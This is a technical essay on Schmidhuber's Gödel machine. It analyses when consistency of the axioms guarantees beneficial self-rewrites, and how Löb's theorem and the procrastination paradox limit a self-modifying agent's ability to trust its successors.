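Schmidhuber accepts that some environments and utility functions prevent a Gödel machine from ever proving a target theorem, for example because the utility depends on the unlimited future. Suppose a machine maximises its long-run average reward per step, which is among the goals he permits. A subroutine uses half the machine's steps to search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If the search succeeds, the machine earns 10 per step from then on. Until then, it earns 0.5 per step from its other work. A candidate program drops the search and earns 1 per step.

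If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the candidate doubles the machine's average reward. If it is false, the present program eventually earns 10 per step and is far better. A proof of the target theorem would therefore give a proof of the conjecture. Nobody knows whether A can prove the conjecture. But if A is sound, there are other searches that never succeed, and A can't prove that they never will. Dropping one of them would be an improvement that A can't prove.

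If the machine has only a trillion steps left, it can check only finitely many even numbers, and a calculation in A can settle whether any of them is a counterexample. Unless someone finds a shortcut, this calculation takes about as long as the search itself, which leaves the machine no time to benefit from the improvement. Schmidhuber acknowledges that a realistic machine can't profit from improvements it can't prove within its limits of time and memory. So the reply from limited lifetimes shows that a proof exists, but the machine may lack the time or memory to find and use it.

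Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. If A is sound, it therefore fails to prove some true equivalences, and the machine may miss a faster subroutine that always gives the same results as the current one. Schmidhuber answers that scientists still regularly prove properties of particular programs and consider the results important. His argument from finite lifetimes also helps, but a subroutine with a single 64-bit input has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs. These are too many to check one by one, so the machine still needs a general argument about the code.

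The reply works better against Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem, which shows that some computable problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, another is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. A machine that runs forever could keep replacing its program without ever reaching a fastest one. But a machine that runs for a limited time processes only finitely many inputs, and the replacement may be no faster on any of them.

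The reply fails against universal priors because a universal prior sums over infinitely many programs even if the agent has only one step left. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) treats finite lifetimes separately. For any one lifetime, the best policy is a finite table of histories and actions, so some program contains it, but no program can produce the right table for every lifetime. The paper's choice between α and β also works when only one reward remains, so for every sound A there is a finite lifetime at which the machine can't prove that one action is better than another, even though the difference is at least 1/8.

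Schmidhuber's other reply is that humans can't do much without a proof either, and he extends it to incomputable environments and to proofs that are hard to find. But people often act without proofs. A programmer who sees that the Goldbach search has failed a billion times may delete it. The Gödel machine's solver can use such evidence when it chooses ordinary actions, but rewriting the code requires a theorem. The machine also can't assign the conjecture a probability of 0.99 and calculate from there, because the ordinary axioms give every theorem probability 1, even if nobody has proved it yet. The machine avoids the programmer's risk of being wrong about the conjecture, but if the conjecture is true and A can't prove it, the machine earns half of what it could have.

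## What does assuming consistency guarantee?

Schmidhuber's main theorem about the Gödel machine, Theorem 4.1, assumes that the axioms A are consistent and concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is better than waiting. This doesn't follow in general, because consistent axioms can't prove both that a rewrite is better and that it isn't, but they can prove whichever of the two is false. Whether consistency is enough depends on how A defines the utilities.

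### Theorem 4.1 and its proof

If the axioms A are consistent and the machine switches to a candidate program because it has proved a target theorem, then starting that program has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one later. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal. This result holds for every utility function that a designer can formalise.

A switch can be globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense even though a better program exists. In a variant of the 80-step example, there is a program that earns 1 a step, but the searcher needs 60 steps to find it and finds nothing else in the meantime. Waiting for it gives 60 × 0.5 + 10 × 1 = 40, while switching now to the candidate that earns 0.7 a step gives 70 × 0.7 = 49, so the switch is globally optimal.

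His proof takes one paragraph. Its steps are:

1. The target theorem compares the utility of executing the present candidate with the utility of leaving the switchbit at 0.
2. If the switchbit stays at 0, the searcher keeps running, so the second utility takes account of every candidate it could find later.
3. If the present candidate were not the best choice, a consistent A could not prove the target theorem.
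4. A has proved the target theorem, so the present candidate is the best choice.

Lines 1 and 2 explain what the target theorem means, and line 4 follows from line 3. The difficulty is in line 3, which amounts to the claim that A is sound for target theorems, meaning that it never proves a false one. Consistency guarantees only that A never proves both a target theorem and its negation.

We can derive line 3 from consistency if we add the premise that A proves the negation of every false target theorem. A consistent A then can't prove any of the false ones. But A is incomplete, so there may be false target theorems that it can't refute, and it could prove one of those and still be consistent.

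In their argument for the suggester-verifier agent, Fallenstein and Soares avoid the gap by asking for a formal system whose theorems are true. That assumption is stronger than Schmidhuber's, and for some agents it is stronger than necessary. I know of no source that works out when consistency is enough, so the division into cases below and the examples of bad switches are my own. The division rests on a standard observation by Hilbert. I assume that A contains basic arithmetic and defines the utilities correctly, and that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

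### Existence claims and universal claims

An existence claim, or Σ₁ sentence, states that some number passes a mechanical check, meaning a check that a program always completes. For example, "this program halts" means that for some number n, the program halts within n steps. A universal claim, or Π₁ sentence, states that every number passes a mechanical check. "This program never halts" and Goldbach's conjecture are both universal claims. The negation of an existence claim is a universal claim, and vice versa.

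If an existence claim is true, A proves it, because some number passes the check and A can prove each step of the check on that number. A true universal claim may have no proof in A, since checking the numbers one at a time never ends.

So a consistent A proves only true universal claims. Suppose A proved Goldbach's conjecture and the conjecture were false. Then some even number N would not be the sum of two primes. A would prove this too, because the proof only requires checking every pair of primes below N. A would therefore prove both the conjecture and its negation, which would make A inconsistent.

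The University of Birmingham credits this argument to Hilbert, who called such universal claims "real" statements and most of the rest of mathematics "ideal". He compared ideal mathematics to the complex numbers, which mathematicians can use to prove facts about ordinary numbers. If we only want real statements from a system, it is enough for its ideal axioms to be consistent, and we don't have to ask whether they are true.

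The argument fails for existence claims. Suppose A proves that a program halts when in fact it runs forever. A can also prove that the program hasn't halted after one step, after two steps, or after any other particular number of steps. None of these theorems contradicts the claim that it eventually halts. Only a proof that the program never halts would contradict it, and A may be unable to prove that universal claim.

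Solovay's system from the first section is an example, because its added axiom, "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", is a false existence claim. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* defines "provable" as "there is a proof", so the axiom means there is a proof of 0 = 1.

### When a finite calculation gives the answer

Suppose the machine has a known number of steps left and finitely many possible inputs at each step, and A specifies every probability and reward as a fraction. Each expected utility is then a finite sum whose exact value can be proved from A. If switching is not better than staying, A proves that it isn't, so a consistent A can't also prove the target theorem. If M contains several distributions, the same calculation is done for each of them.

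In this case, consistency is enough for Theorem 4.1 as Schmidhuber states it, and Solovay's system would be safe to use. In the gamble from the first section, accepting is worth 8 and refusing is worth 10. Solovay's system proves 8 < 10, like any other system with basic arithmetic. If its false axiom also led to a proof of 8 > 10, the system would be inconsistent.

The calculation doesn't have to be practical, because a system that proves a sentence and its negation is inconsistent no matter how long the proofs are.

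However, A has to define the probability by a calculation. Suppose A defines the probability of winning the gamble as 0.9 if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and 0.1 otherwise. The probability is a fraction either way, but A has no procedure for working out which. Solovay's system proves that the probability is 0.9, and therefore that accepting is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. Accepting is actually worth 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the agent should have refused.

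### When a program can approximate the utilities

If the machine has an unlimited lifetime and discounts later rewards, its expected utility is an infinite sum. A program may still be able to approximate this sum to any desired accuracy. Suppose A uses such programs to define x, the utility of switching, and y, the utility of staying. Given any n, each program outputs a fraction within 1/2^n of the true value.

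If switching is worse, A can prove x < y by calculating both values until their ranges no longer overlap, as with a single computable environment in the previous section. If A is consistent, it therefore never proves that switching is at least as good.

Fallenstein and Soares write out the relaxed target theorem for discounted rewards in a form that makes the calculation explicit. Let a(t) and f(t) be the expected rewards at step t if the agent takes the suggested action and if it takes the fallback action. Both lie between 0 and 1. Let γ(t) be the discount factor at step t. The suggested action is at least as good as the fallback if, for all numbers S and S′,

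γ(0)a(0) + … + γ(S)a(S) + [γ(S+1) + γ(S+2) + …] ≥ γ(0)f(0) + … + γ(S′)f(S′)

The left side adds up the rewards of the suggested action until step S and counts the maximum reward for every later step. The right side adds up the rewards of the fallback until step S′ and counts no reward after that. If the rewards, the discount factors and the sum of all the discount factors are fractions that a program can compute, it can check the inequality for any S and S′, so the whole sentence is a universal claim.

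For example, let γ(t) = 1/2^t, so that the discount factors add up to 2. Suppose the suggested action earns 0.5 a step and the fallback earns 0.6. For S = S′ = 2, the left side is 1.125 and the right side is 1.05, so the inequality holds. For S = S′ = 3, the left side is 0.5 × 1.875 + 0.125 = 1.0625 and the right side is 0.6 × 1.875 = 1.125, so the inequality fails. A can prove that it fails, so a consistent A doesn't prove the target theorem for this action.

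Fallenstein and Soares use the universal form for another purpose, to let an agent trust the proofs of a later version of itself. Together with Hilbert's observation, the universal form also shows that their suggester-verifier agent needs a weaker assumption than the one they make. With utilities of this sort, the agent does at least as well as its fallback if its formal system is consistent.

Consistency guarantees less for the strict target theorem, x > y. This theorem and its reverse, y > x, are both existence claims, since each means that for some n the approximations separate the two values in that order. If either is true, A proves it, and consistency prevents A from proving the other. If x and y are equal, both claims are false, but A may be unable to refute them. A consistent A can then prove that one of two equal options is better.

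For example, staying is worth 0.5, and switching is worth 0.5 plus a bonus. A program sets the bonus by checking 1, 2, 3 and so on for a number that codes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic. If the first such number is n, the bonus is 1/2^n. Solovay's system proves that such a number exists, so it proves that the bonus is positive and that switching is better. In fact no such number exists, so the bonus is 0 and the options are equally good.

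The machine loses nothing by switching, but it doesn't get the higher utility that Theorem 4.1 guarantees. Now suppose that switching also subtracts 0.01 from the machine's utility. Once A has checked the first six numbers, it can prove that the bonus is at most 1/2^7, or about 0.008. This is less than 0.01, so A proves that staying is better, and if A is consistent, it doesn't prove the opposite.

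A designer who wants a real improvement can require a margin. If A is consistent and proves that switching is better by at least 0.1, then this is true, because "x ≥ y + 0.1" is again a universal claim. However, the machine then ignores improvements smaller than 0.1.

These arguments need one more condition if the target theorem covers a set M of distributions. Refuting a false target theorem requires a distribution in M for which switching is worse, and A must be able to prove that this distribution belongs to M. That can be a problem if M is the set of all computable distributions, because A may be unable to prove that a given program always produces an output and so computes a distribution.

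### When no program can approximate the utilities

Let A be Solovay's system, together with definitions of the machine and its utilities. At step t1, the machine can switch to a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. The program checks every number in turn and never gives up. If it ever finds a contradiction, however late, the machine receives 1. If the machine leaves the switchbit at 0, it receives 0.5 at once and can earn nothing more. A proves the target theorem as follows:

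1. Some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic, by the added axiom.
2. The candidate program checks every number in turn, from its code and the hardware axioms.
3. The program eventually finds a contradiction, from lines 1 and 2.
4. Switching is worth 1, from line 3 and the definition of the utility.
5. Staying is worth 0.5, from the definition of the utility.
6. Switching is worth more than staying, from lines 4 and 5.

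The machine switches and searches forever. Switching is really worth 0, so the machine loses 0.5 by switching. A is consistent and the utility function is easy to formalise, so the example satisfies both conditions of Theorem 4.1, but the theorem's conclusion is false for it.

The relaxed target theorem would not have prevented the switch, because A also proves that switching is at least as good as staying. Requiring a margin of 0.1 would not have prevented it either, because A proves a difference of 0.5. If staying were worth 0.99, A would still prove that switching is better, and the machine would lose almost everything it could have had.

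A program can simply output the value 0, but A has no method for computing the utility from its definition to within a known error. Even after a million failed checks, the definition still allows a payment of 1. "Switching is worth less than 0.5" is a universal claim because it means that every number fails the check. The claim is true, but A can't prove it, so the false target theorem leads to no contradiction.

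Small changes to the example restore the guarantee. If the machine has only a trillion steps left, A can calculate that the search won't succeed in that time. If a payment at step n is worth only 0.9^n, then after six failed steps the search is worth at most 0.9^7, or about 0.48, and A proves that staying is better. The example also depends on the search having memory that can grow. A program with fixed memory and no inputs eventually returns to an earlier state and repeats itself, so a finite calculation can settle whether it will ever succeed.

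A short lifetime doesn't always help, because Leike and Hutter's choice between α and β arises even when only one reward remains. Their universal prior makes β better if a certain program halts, and α better if it doesn't. If that program searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, Solovay's system proves that it halts, and hence that β is better by at least 1/8. In fact the program never halts, and α is better by at least 1/8. Schmidhuber's theorem is meant to cover machines that face choices like this one, since he allows limit-computable distributions in M.

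If A is consistent, a proof of each sentence in the top row of this table guarantees what stands below it:

| How A defines the utilities | Switching > staying | Switching ≥ staying | Switching ≥ staying + 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a calculation that ends | Switching is better | Switching is at least as good | Switching is better by at least 0.1 |
| By approximations with a known error | Switching is at least as good | Switching is at least as good | Switching is better by at least 0.1 |
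| In some other way | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

No designer would deliberately add "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to A, but other false existence claims can look much more reasonable. A designer might add "this planning program finishes" as a useful axiom because similar programs have always finished. If the program never finishes, A may well remain consistent, and no amount of waiting will refute the axiom. The machine can also add axioms itself, but in Schmidhuber's example it adds only theorems it could already derive, which does no harm.

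Gödel's original proof of the first incompleteness theorem assumed ω-consistency, a stronger condition than consistency that rules out Solovay's system. A system is ω-consistent if it never proves that some number has a property while also refuting this for 0, 1, 2 and every other particular number. Solovay's system proves that some number codes a contradiction, but refutes this for each particular number. If Theorem 4.1 assumed ω-consistency, the contradiction search would not be a counterexample to it. But an ω-consistent system can still prove false sentences that combine "for every" and "there is" in more complicated ways, so this condition doesn't cover every utility that a designer can formalise either.

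If the machine switches to a new program because of a false target theorem, it may have no later chance to correct the mistake. In the contradiction search, for example, the new program contains no proof searcher and nothing that could stop the search.

### Axioms that are false of the world

A machine can also make bad rewrites when everything A proves about numbers is true. The agent in the first section took a bad gamble because its axioms, though consistent, contained the wrong probability of winning. The gasoline robot can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an environment axiom gives a probability of 0.8 that there is a depot at the second destination, when the real probability is 0.3. The robot proves that driving there is worth 8 hours, when it is really worth 3, and passes up the certain 5 hours at the first depot.

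Solovay's axiom has a different defect, which is that it is false about the whole numbers, and no change to the environment would make it true. In the contradiction search, the designer has to find out about arithmetic instead of the depots in the gasoline example.

A stronger assumption about A, such as that all its theorems are true, can't correct a wrong definition of EU. In a suggester-verifier agent that uses ZFC, the wrong probability would be part of that definition, so the theorem that the second destination has a higher EU would be true. The agent would make the wrong choice even if every theorem of ZFC is true, because the designer defined the wrong quantity.

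The robot may not discover the error from experience either. Suppose it visits 20 places like the second destination and finds no depot at any of them. Its axioms treat the depots as independent, so they give this outcome a probability of 0.2^20, or about 1 in 100 trillion. A human would discard the axiom that sets the probability of a depot at 0.8 long before then. But the robot's observations don't contradict that axiom, so A remains consistent, and the robot still proves that the next place has a depot with probability 0.8. To replace the axiom by a rewrite, the robot would have to prove in A that the replacement leads to higher utility. But according to A, a robot that believed the probability was 0.3 would pass up good trips.

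The robot could learn from its failures if the designer had listed several possible probabilities and given each a weight. But the real probability would have to be among them, or close to one of them, and consistency doesn't guarantee that.

Hardware axioms can be false in the same way. Schmidhuber notes that physical hardware makes errors, and he proposes that a realistic Gödel machine account for them by extending its probability calculations to the hardware itself. The machine could then derive only statements that are true with some probability, and its procedure for checking proofs would have to allow for this. Theorem 4.1 assumes an ordinary formal system, so it would need restating for such a machine.

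The consistency assumption also has to cover the machine's observations, because the machine adds them to A as theorems. Schmidhuber warns that some parts of memory change while the machine reads them. The instruction pointer, for example, changes many times while the machine reads its value. If the machine recorded a value with the wrong time, the resulting theorem could contradict the hardware axioms, even if the original axioms were consistent. His machine therefore follows a fixed procedure that tests whether a part of memory can be read reliably, then labels the observation with a time that allows for the delay.

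### A restatement from 2026

Zhang and colleagues restate the Gödel machine's six groups of axioms, its target theorem and Theorem 4.1 in an appendix to their 2026 paper on self-reference in language models. They state the guarantee under the same two conditions, that the utility function is formalizable and A is consistent.

They then transfer the guarantee to a design of their own. In general, their program simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and changes the code accordingly. To compare it with the Gödel machine, they use a version whose evaluator accepts a change only if the simulation contains a valid proof of a target theorem and the time t1 has not yet passed. They prove that this version is equivalent to a Gödel machine with the same A and u, meaning that both go through the same sequence of rewrites and behave the same way between them.

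In their proof that the guarantee carries over, Zhang and colleagues state a step that Schmidhuber leaves implicit: "consistency of A turns the proof into a true utility comparison". This is line 3 of the original proof, and the contradiction search is a counterexample to it. By their equivalence theorem, the counterexample also applies to their own program. If a Gödel machine with Solovay's system gives up 0.5 for the endless search, so does the equivalent program. The program's evaluator doesn't prevent this, because it checks only that the proof is valid in A.

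The restatement also keeps the other assumptions. The lifetime may be unknown, and the distributions can be any that the axioms allow, so the theorem still covers utilities that no program can approximate. The designer supplies A and u, and the guarantee applies to the actual world only if the environment axioms are true of it. Zhang and colleagues tie u to external rewards that the program can't rewrite. This protects the rewards from tampering, but it doesn't make the program's predictions of them correct. A rewrite can change the part of the program that contains the text of A, so a program that has accepted one false target theorem may then replace its axioms.

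The main text of the paper makes weaker claims than the appendix. Zhang and colleagues observe there that a consistent system cannot prove its own soundness, the property that the proof in the appendix needs. They also write that a self-improving program of their general kind gives up global optimality and approaches it only as its simulations grow longer. In the appendix, every rewrite is globally optimal however short the simulations are. I think both statements can be true only if "global optimality" means, in the main text, finding the best program and, in the appendix, doing better than waiting. Zhang and colleagues find partial self-knowledge in existing language models but no evidence that any of them meets the paper's formal definition, so neither version of the guarantee applies to them.

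Either of two changes would repair the theorem in both papers. One is to assume that A is sound for target theorems. The proof then needs only its first two lines and the truth of what A has proved. The other is to keep the assumption of consistency, restrict the theorem to utilities that A can calculate or approximate with a known error, and conclude only that the utility is at least as high, rather than higher. The second change is better for a designer who can accept discounted rewards and a computable environment, because it assumes less, although the machine can't prove even the consistency of A.

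## Can the agent prove that its own system is consistent?

By the second incompleteness theorem, a Gödel machine whose system A is consistent can't prove "A is consistent" in A. More computing time won't help, because no proof exists. The machine doesn't need this sentence to check a proof it already has. But it runs into difficulty when it considers a successor that will also act on proofs in A, because it then has to judge theorems that nobody has proved yet.

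### Löb's theorem

Let S be a sentence that the agent has neither proved nor refuted, such as Goldbach's conjecture. The agent might at least try to prove that A is reliable about S, which means proving the sentence "if A proves S, then S". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if A proves this sentence, then A also proves S, so proving it is no easier than proving S itself.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem in a few steps:

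1. Suppose A proves "if A proves S, then S".
2. Let B be the system A with not-S as an extra axiom. By line 1, B proves "A does not prove S".
3. A contradiction in B would give a proof of S in A, and basic arithmetic is enough to prove this connection. So B proves "B is consistent".
4. By the second incompleteness theorem, B is inconsistent.
5. Adding not-S to A therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that A proves S.

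If S is 0 = 1, then "if A proves S, then S" amounts to "A is consistent", because 0 = 1 is false. By Löb's theorem, if A proves this, it also proves 0 = 1, which is the second incompleteness theorem again. Löb's theorem also applies to every other sentence, including the target theorems that a successor might prove.

### What the designer believes and the agent can't derive

The designer of a suggester-verifier agent has a simple argument that the agent is safe. The agent either takes its fallback action or takes an action for which it has a proof. Everything A proves is true, so the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy.

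The agent can prove the first of these statements in A by examining its own code, but it can't prove the second. The designer believes the second for reasons other than a proof in A, for example because the axioms of ZFC seem true of sets.

For some utilities, the only assumption the agent lacks is that A is consistent. If the target theorem is a universal claim, as it is for discounted rewards that a program can compute, a consistent A proves it only if it is true. Hilbert's argument for this is elementary enough to be formalized in A. So A proves "if A is consistent, then every universal claim that A proves is true", and the agent can derive "if A is consistent, my successor will do at least as well as its fallback policy". It can't drop the condition, because it can't prove that A is consistent.

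The designer could add the statement "A is consistent" to the agent's original axioms, A. The agent could then prove that a successor's axioms are consistent if the successor uses only A, but not if it also uses the new axiom.

### An agent considers a successor

AIXI assumes that its future selves will maximise expected utility. Fallenstein and Soares study an agent that treats its future selves as part of the environment, so it has to prove that they will behave well. They ask what a suggester-verifier agent must prove before it can turn itself into another suggester-verifier agent.

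The agent uses the system A, has observed o and is considering an action a. Among other things, this action would install a successor with its own suggester, fallback policy and system A′. The successor will observe o′ and take the action successor(o′). With probability P′(∗), the successor never gets to choose in the normal way, for example because someone has taken it apart. The utility in that case is EU′(∗).

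Fallenstein and Soares's derivation uses four conditions, each of which A has to prove:

1. EU(o, a) = P′(∗) × EU′(∗) + Σ P′(o′) × EU′(o′, successor(o′)), where the sum covers every possible observation o′. This means that a really does install the successor.
2. P′(∗) × EU′(∗) + Σ P′(o′) × EU′(o′, fallback′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)). Installing the successor and then always following its fallback policy would be at least as good as the agent's present fallback action.
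3. For every o′, EU′(o′, successor(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, fallback′(o′)). The successor's actual choices are at least as good as its fallback policy.
4. For every property φ and every number n, if A′ proves φ(n), then φ(n). The successor's theorems are true.

Suppose the successor will see a red light with probability 0.5, see a green one with probability 0.4, and be out of action with probability 0.1. Being out of action is worth 0. Its fallback action is worth 0.6 after red and 0.5 after green, so its fallback policy is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the agent's own fallback action is worth 0.5, condition 2 holds. Under condition 3, the successor's choices cannot lower the total. If its suggester finds an action worth 0.8 after red, the total rises to 0.6.

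The agent can prove the target theorem without knowing which actions the successor will choose. This matters because an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, as MIRI's *New report* explains in introducing a later paper by Fallenstein and Soares. MIRI calls this the Vingean principle. It regards formal proof as the best available model of abstract reasoning about a successor, although it doubts that real agents would base all their behaviour on proofs.

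Condition 3 follows from condition 4. Let φ(o′, a′) be the successor's own target theorem, EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, fallback′(o′)). The derivation then runs as follows:

- By examining the successor's code, A proves that for every o′, either A′ proves φ(o′, successor(o′)) or the successor takes its fallback action.
- If A′ proves φ(o′, successor(o′)), the inequality is true by condition 4.
- If the successor takes its fallback action, both sides of the inequality are equal.
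- Condition 3 therefore holds, and together with conditions 1 and 2 it gives EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)), which is the target theorem.

Conditions 1 and 2 concern the environment, and an agent with suitable axioms may well be able to prove them. Condition 4 concerns only the two formal systems.

### The same system on both sides

An agent that changes a small part of its code would normally want to keep its formal system, so that A′ is A. A designer can write axioms that satisfy condition 4 in this case, because a system's axioms can refer to the system itself, as a program can contain its own description. But if φ(n) is 0 = 1, condition 4 becomes "if A proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". A would then prove its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem A is inconsistent.

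Löb's theorem also rules out assuming condition 4 only for the successor's target theorems, which are the only theorems the derivation uses it for. With this weaker assumption, A would still prove φ(o′, a′) for every observation and every action, and so would prove that the successor's fallback policy is the worst possible policy. In the example with the lights, A would prove that an action worth 0.2 after red is at least as good as the fallback action, which is worth 0.6. If A can also calculate these two values, it is again inconsistent.

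ZFC, which most mathematicians believe to be consistent, doesn't satisfy condition 4 for itself. An agent that uses ZFC therefore can't complete the derivation when it considers a successor that also uses ZFC, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) gives the earlier account, in which a parent agent wants to build a child that acts only on proofs that the child's actions serve the parent's goal. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains that a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it, so that the property repeats over time as a tile repeats across a floor.

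Fallenstein and Soares conclude that an agent that uses ZFC can't rewrite itself into a successor that also uses ZFC. That is too strong as a general statement, because one derivation failing doesn't show that every other derivation fails. If there are only two possible observations, for example, the agent can run the successor's code on both. Each run ends either in the fallback action or in an action with a complete proof in ZFC, which the agent can use as its own without assuming anything about ZFC's other theorems.

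But this means doing all the successor's work in advance. It doesn't help an agent that wants a successor that can find proofs the agent can't, or one that will face more observations than the agent can try out.

### The procrastination paradox

The formal result might look like a technicality about proofs. Fallenstein and Soares therefore give an example in which an agent makes an obvious mistake by trusting its future self. The agent's goal is that a certain button gets pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same code. It reasons:

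1. If I do nothing now, then at the next step I will either press the button or do nothing again.
2. I will do nothing again only if I have proved that the button will still get pressed.
3. Whatever I prove is true.
4. The button will therefore get pressed in either case, so I can do nothing now.

The same reasoning is available at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

To formalise the example, let pressing be the fallback action, with utility 1, and let the utility of doing nothing be the utility of whatever the same agent does at the next step. If A satisfies condition 4 for itself, the derivation above proves that doing nothing is at least as good as pressing. But if the agent does nothing at every step, the utility at each step depends only on the next, and the definition reduces to "the utility of doing nothing equals the utility of doing nothing", which is true of any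 number. A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* compares this to an induction without a base case.

An agent that uses ZFC presses the button as its fallback action because it can't prove that doing nothing is safe. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as the solution to the paradox in ZFC, and warn that a method for overcoming the obstacle could bring the paradox back.

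Giving each successor a different system is not enough to avoid it. Yudkowsky, in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an infinite series of systems that extend Peano arithmetic, in which each system proves that the next one is sound. Such systems have only nonstandard models, meaning that their axioms are true only of structures with extra "numbers" besides 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each system must therefore prove something false about the ordinary whole numbers, as Solovay's does. As jessicata describes, the agents prove that the button will eventually get pressed, although it never will. This can happen even if their systems are consistent, because a consistent system can prove a false existence claim, such as "There is a step at which the button gets pressed".

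The paradox also arises without formal proofs. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reconstructs it with an imaginary device that gives the probabilities of programs' outputs, even for programs that consult the device. Each agent in an endless series must press the button if the probability that a later agent presses it is below 1, and may otherwise do as it likes. Suppose the probability that agent 5 or a later agent presses were below 1. The probability that agent 6 or a later agent presses would then be below 1 too, so agent 5 would have to press, which would make the first probability 1, a contradiction. So the device must always give probability 1 that a later agent will press the button. But then no agent is obliged to press it, and the device's answers remain consistent even if none does.

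One reply is that the paradox needs an endless chain of agents. If there is a known last step, the agent at that step has no successor to rely on, so it has to press the button itself. Another remedy is to make the reward shrink the longer the agents wait. If pressing at step n is worth only 0.9^n, doing nothing is clearly worse than pressing now. jessicata thinks one can probably prove that the agents act optimally when they discount later rewards. Another commenter finds the paradox hard to take seriously, because so many methods of reasoning fail on infinite decision problems.

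These replies work against the informal reasoning, but a system that satisfies condition 4 for itself is inconsistent whatever the agent's lifetime, so even at the last step it proves that doing nothing is as good as pressing.

### Can a Gödel machine approve another Gödel machine?

Fallenstein and Soares apply their results to Schmidhuber's design, which they treat as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain such an agent. Doing nothing counts as a rewrite that produces an identical agent.

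They argue that a Gödel machine can't approve a successor that uses the same system, because the machine can't prove that the system is consistent. It could approve successors with weaker systems, but they consider this undesirable.

A variant of the 80-step example shows how the obstacle affects a particular rewrite. In the original example, the candidate earned 0.7 a step and contained no proof searcher, so the machine could prove that switching to it was worth 49, compared with at most 48.8 for waiting. In the variant, the candidate also has a searcher that uses A and takes no time away from its other work. No program can earn more than 0.7 a step, and installing one takes 10 steps, so any further rewrite would reduce the reward. The utilities are finite calculations, so if A is consistent, it proves no false target theorem about them. In that case the searcher never triggers a rewrite,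 and the new candidate is also worth 49.

The machine can't prove this by the same argument, because the argument assumes that A is consistent. If A were inconsistent, the candidate might work for one step, find a proof that a worthless program is better and install that program, for a total reward of 0.7. The machine could rule this out by tracing the searcher through all the remaining steps, but that would take about as long as running it.

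So the machine can easily justify the candidate without a searcher but not the one with a searcher. Schmidhuber, however, expects that in many cases the machine will keep its proof searcher and only speed up parts of it or change the order in which it generates proofs. He allows that the machine may delete the searcher in "uninteresting environments", where the best policy is to repeat one action forever as fast as possible. The Löbian obstacle gives the machine a reason to prefer successors without a searcher in other environments too, because a program that never acts on new proofs is easier to justify.

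The obstacle doesn't contradict Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which covers only rewrites that the machine makes. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much without a proof either, but that reply fails here, because the designer of the first Gödel machine had no proof in A that its searcher, which uses A, was safe, and installed it anyway. Fallenstein and Soares want an agent to be able to justify its successor by the same argument that justified the agent to its designer, but A can't reproduce that argument.

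### Can it prove that a rewrite beats staying as it is?

Fallenstein and Soares also argue that a Gödel machine can't prove the strict target theorem for any rewrite. The machine would have to prove that the rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is, and if it stays as it is, it will keep acting on proofs in A. If A is inconsistent, the machine might later find a proof that exploits the inconsistency and happens to lead it to install an optimal policy. The machine can't rule this out, so they conclude that it can't prove that any action is strictly better than its fallback.

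The original 80-step proof is a counterexample. Suppose A is inconsistent and the machine is as lucky as possible. It waits for a single step, earning 0.5, and then finds a faulty proof that makes it install the best program there is. Installation takes 10 steps, and no program earns more than 0.7 a step, so the total is

0.5 + 69 × 0.7 = 48.8

which is still less than 49. The proof sets a limit on what the machine could earn with any program it might install later, and it makes no difference whether the proof that leads to the installation is a good one. The machine can therefore prove that switching is strictly better without proving or assuming that A is consistent.

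This works because the axioms cap the reward and waiting reduces utility. Without the cap, a lucky machine might install a program that earns 1 a step and end up with 69.5. If waiting did not reduce utility, as in the button example, a future self that pressed the button for a bad reason would get the same utility as one that pressed it now, so pressing now would not be provably better. In general, the rewrite's guaranteed minimum utility must be higher than the maximum for anything the machine's present program could turn into.

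A proof of A's consistency usually wouldn't help to establish such a maximum, because a consistent machine may also find an optimal policy through a valid proof. This possibility kept the machine from accepting the candidate that earns 0.65 a step. Trust in A supports a minimum for what a future self will earn, but even complete trust would have given the machine no reason to think that the search would fail.

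The argument about lucky mistakes therefore shows less than Fallenstein and Soares claim. It is a good objection to a proof that assumes the machine will never stumble on something better, but the machine doesn't always need this assumption.

### Which rewrites are blocked?

The Löbian obstacle blocks a rewrite if the only reason to expect a good result is that the successor will act on true theorems of A. Many rewrites have some other justification.

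The simplest case is replacing the whole program with one that never rewrites itself. The machine can work out the new program's value from that program's code and the environment axioms. A's future theorems affect only the value of keeping the current program, and an upper bound on that value may be enough.

A rewrite of the solver alone can also succeed, even though the searcher remains. Suppose a new subroutine produces the same outputs at the same steps but executes fewer instructions, which saves a penalty of 0.01 a step. Suppose also that the change doesn't affect which proofs the searcher finds or when. Any later rewrite, good or disastrous, then happens at the same step with or without the new subroutine, so its effects cancel out when the two cases are compared. The machine gains at least the penalties it saves before that step. This second condition is demanding, because proof techniques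 can read the machine's memory, and a change to the solver's code might lead them to different proofs.

Speeding up the searcher is harder to justify, although Schmidhuber uses it as his example of a proof that may be easy. A faster searcher mainly lets the machine make its later rewrites sooner, which helps only if those rewrites are improvements. If A is inconsistent, the machine may reach a ruinous rewrite sooner. The proof is easier if the searcher continues at its old pace and the machine gives the time it saves to the solver.

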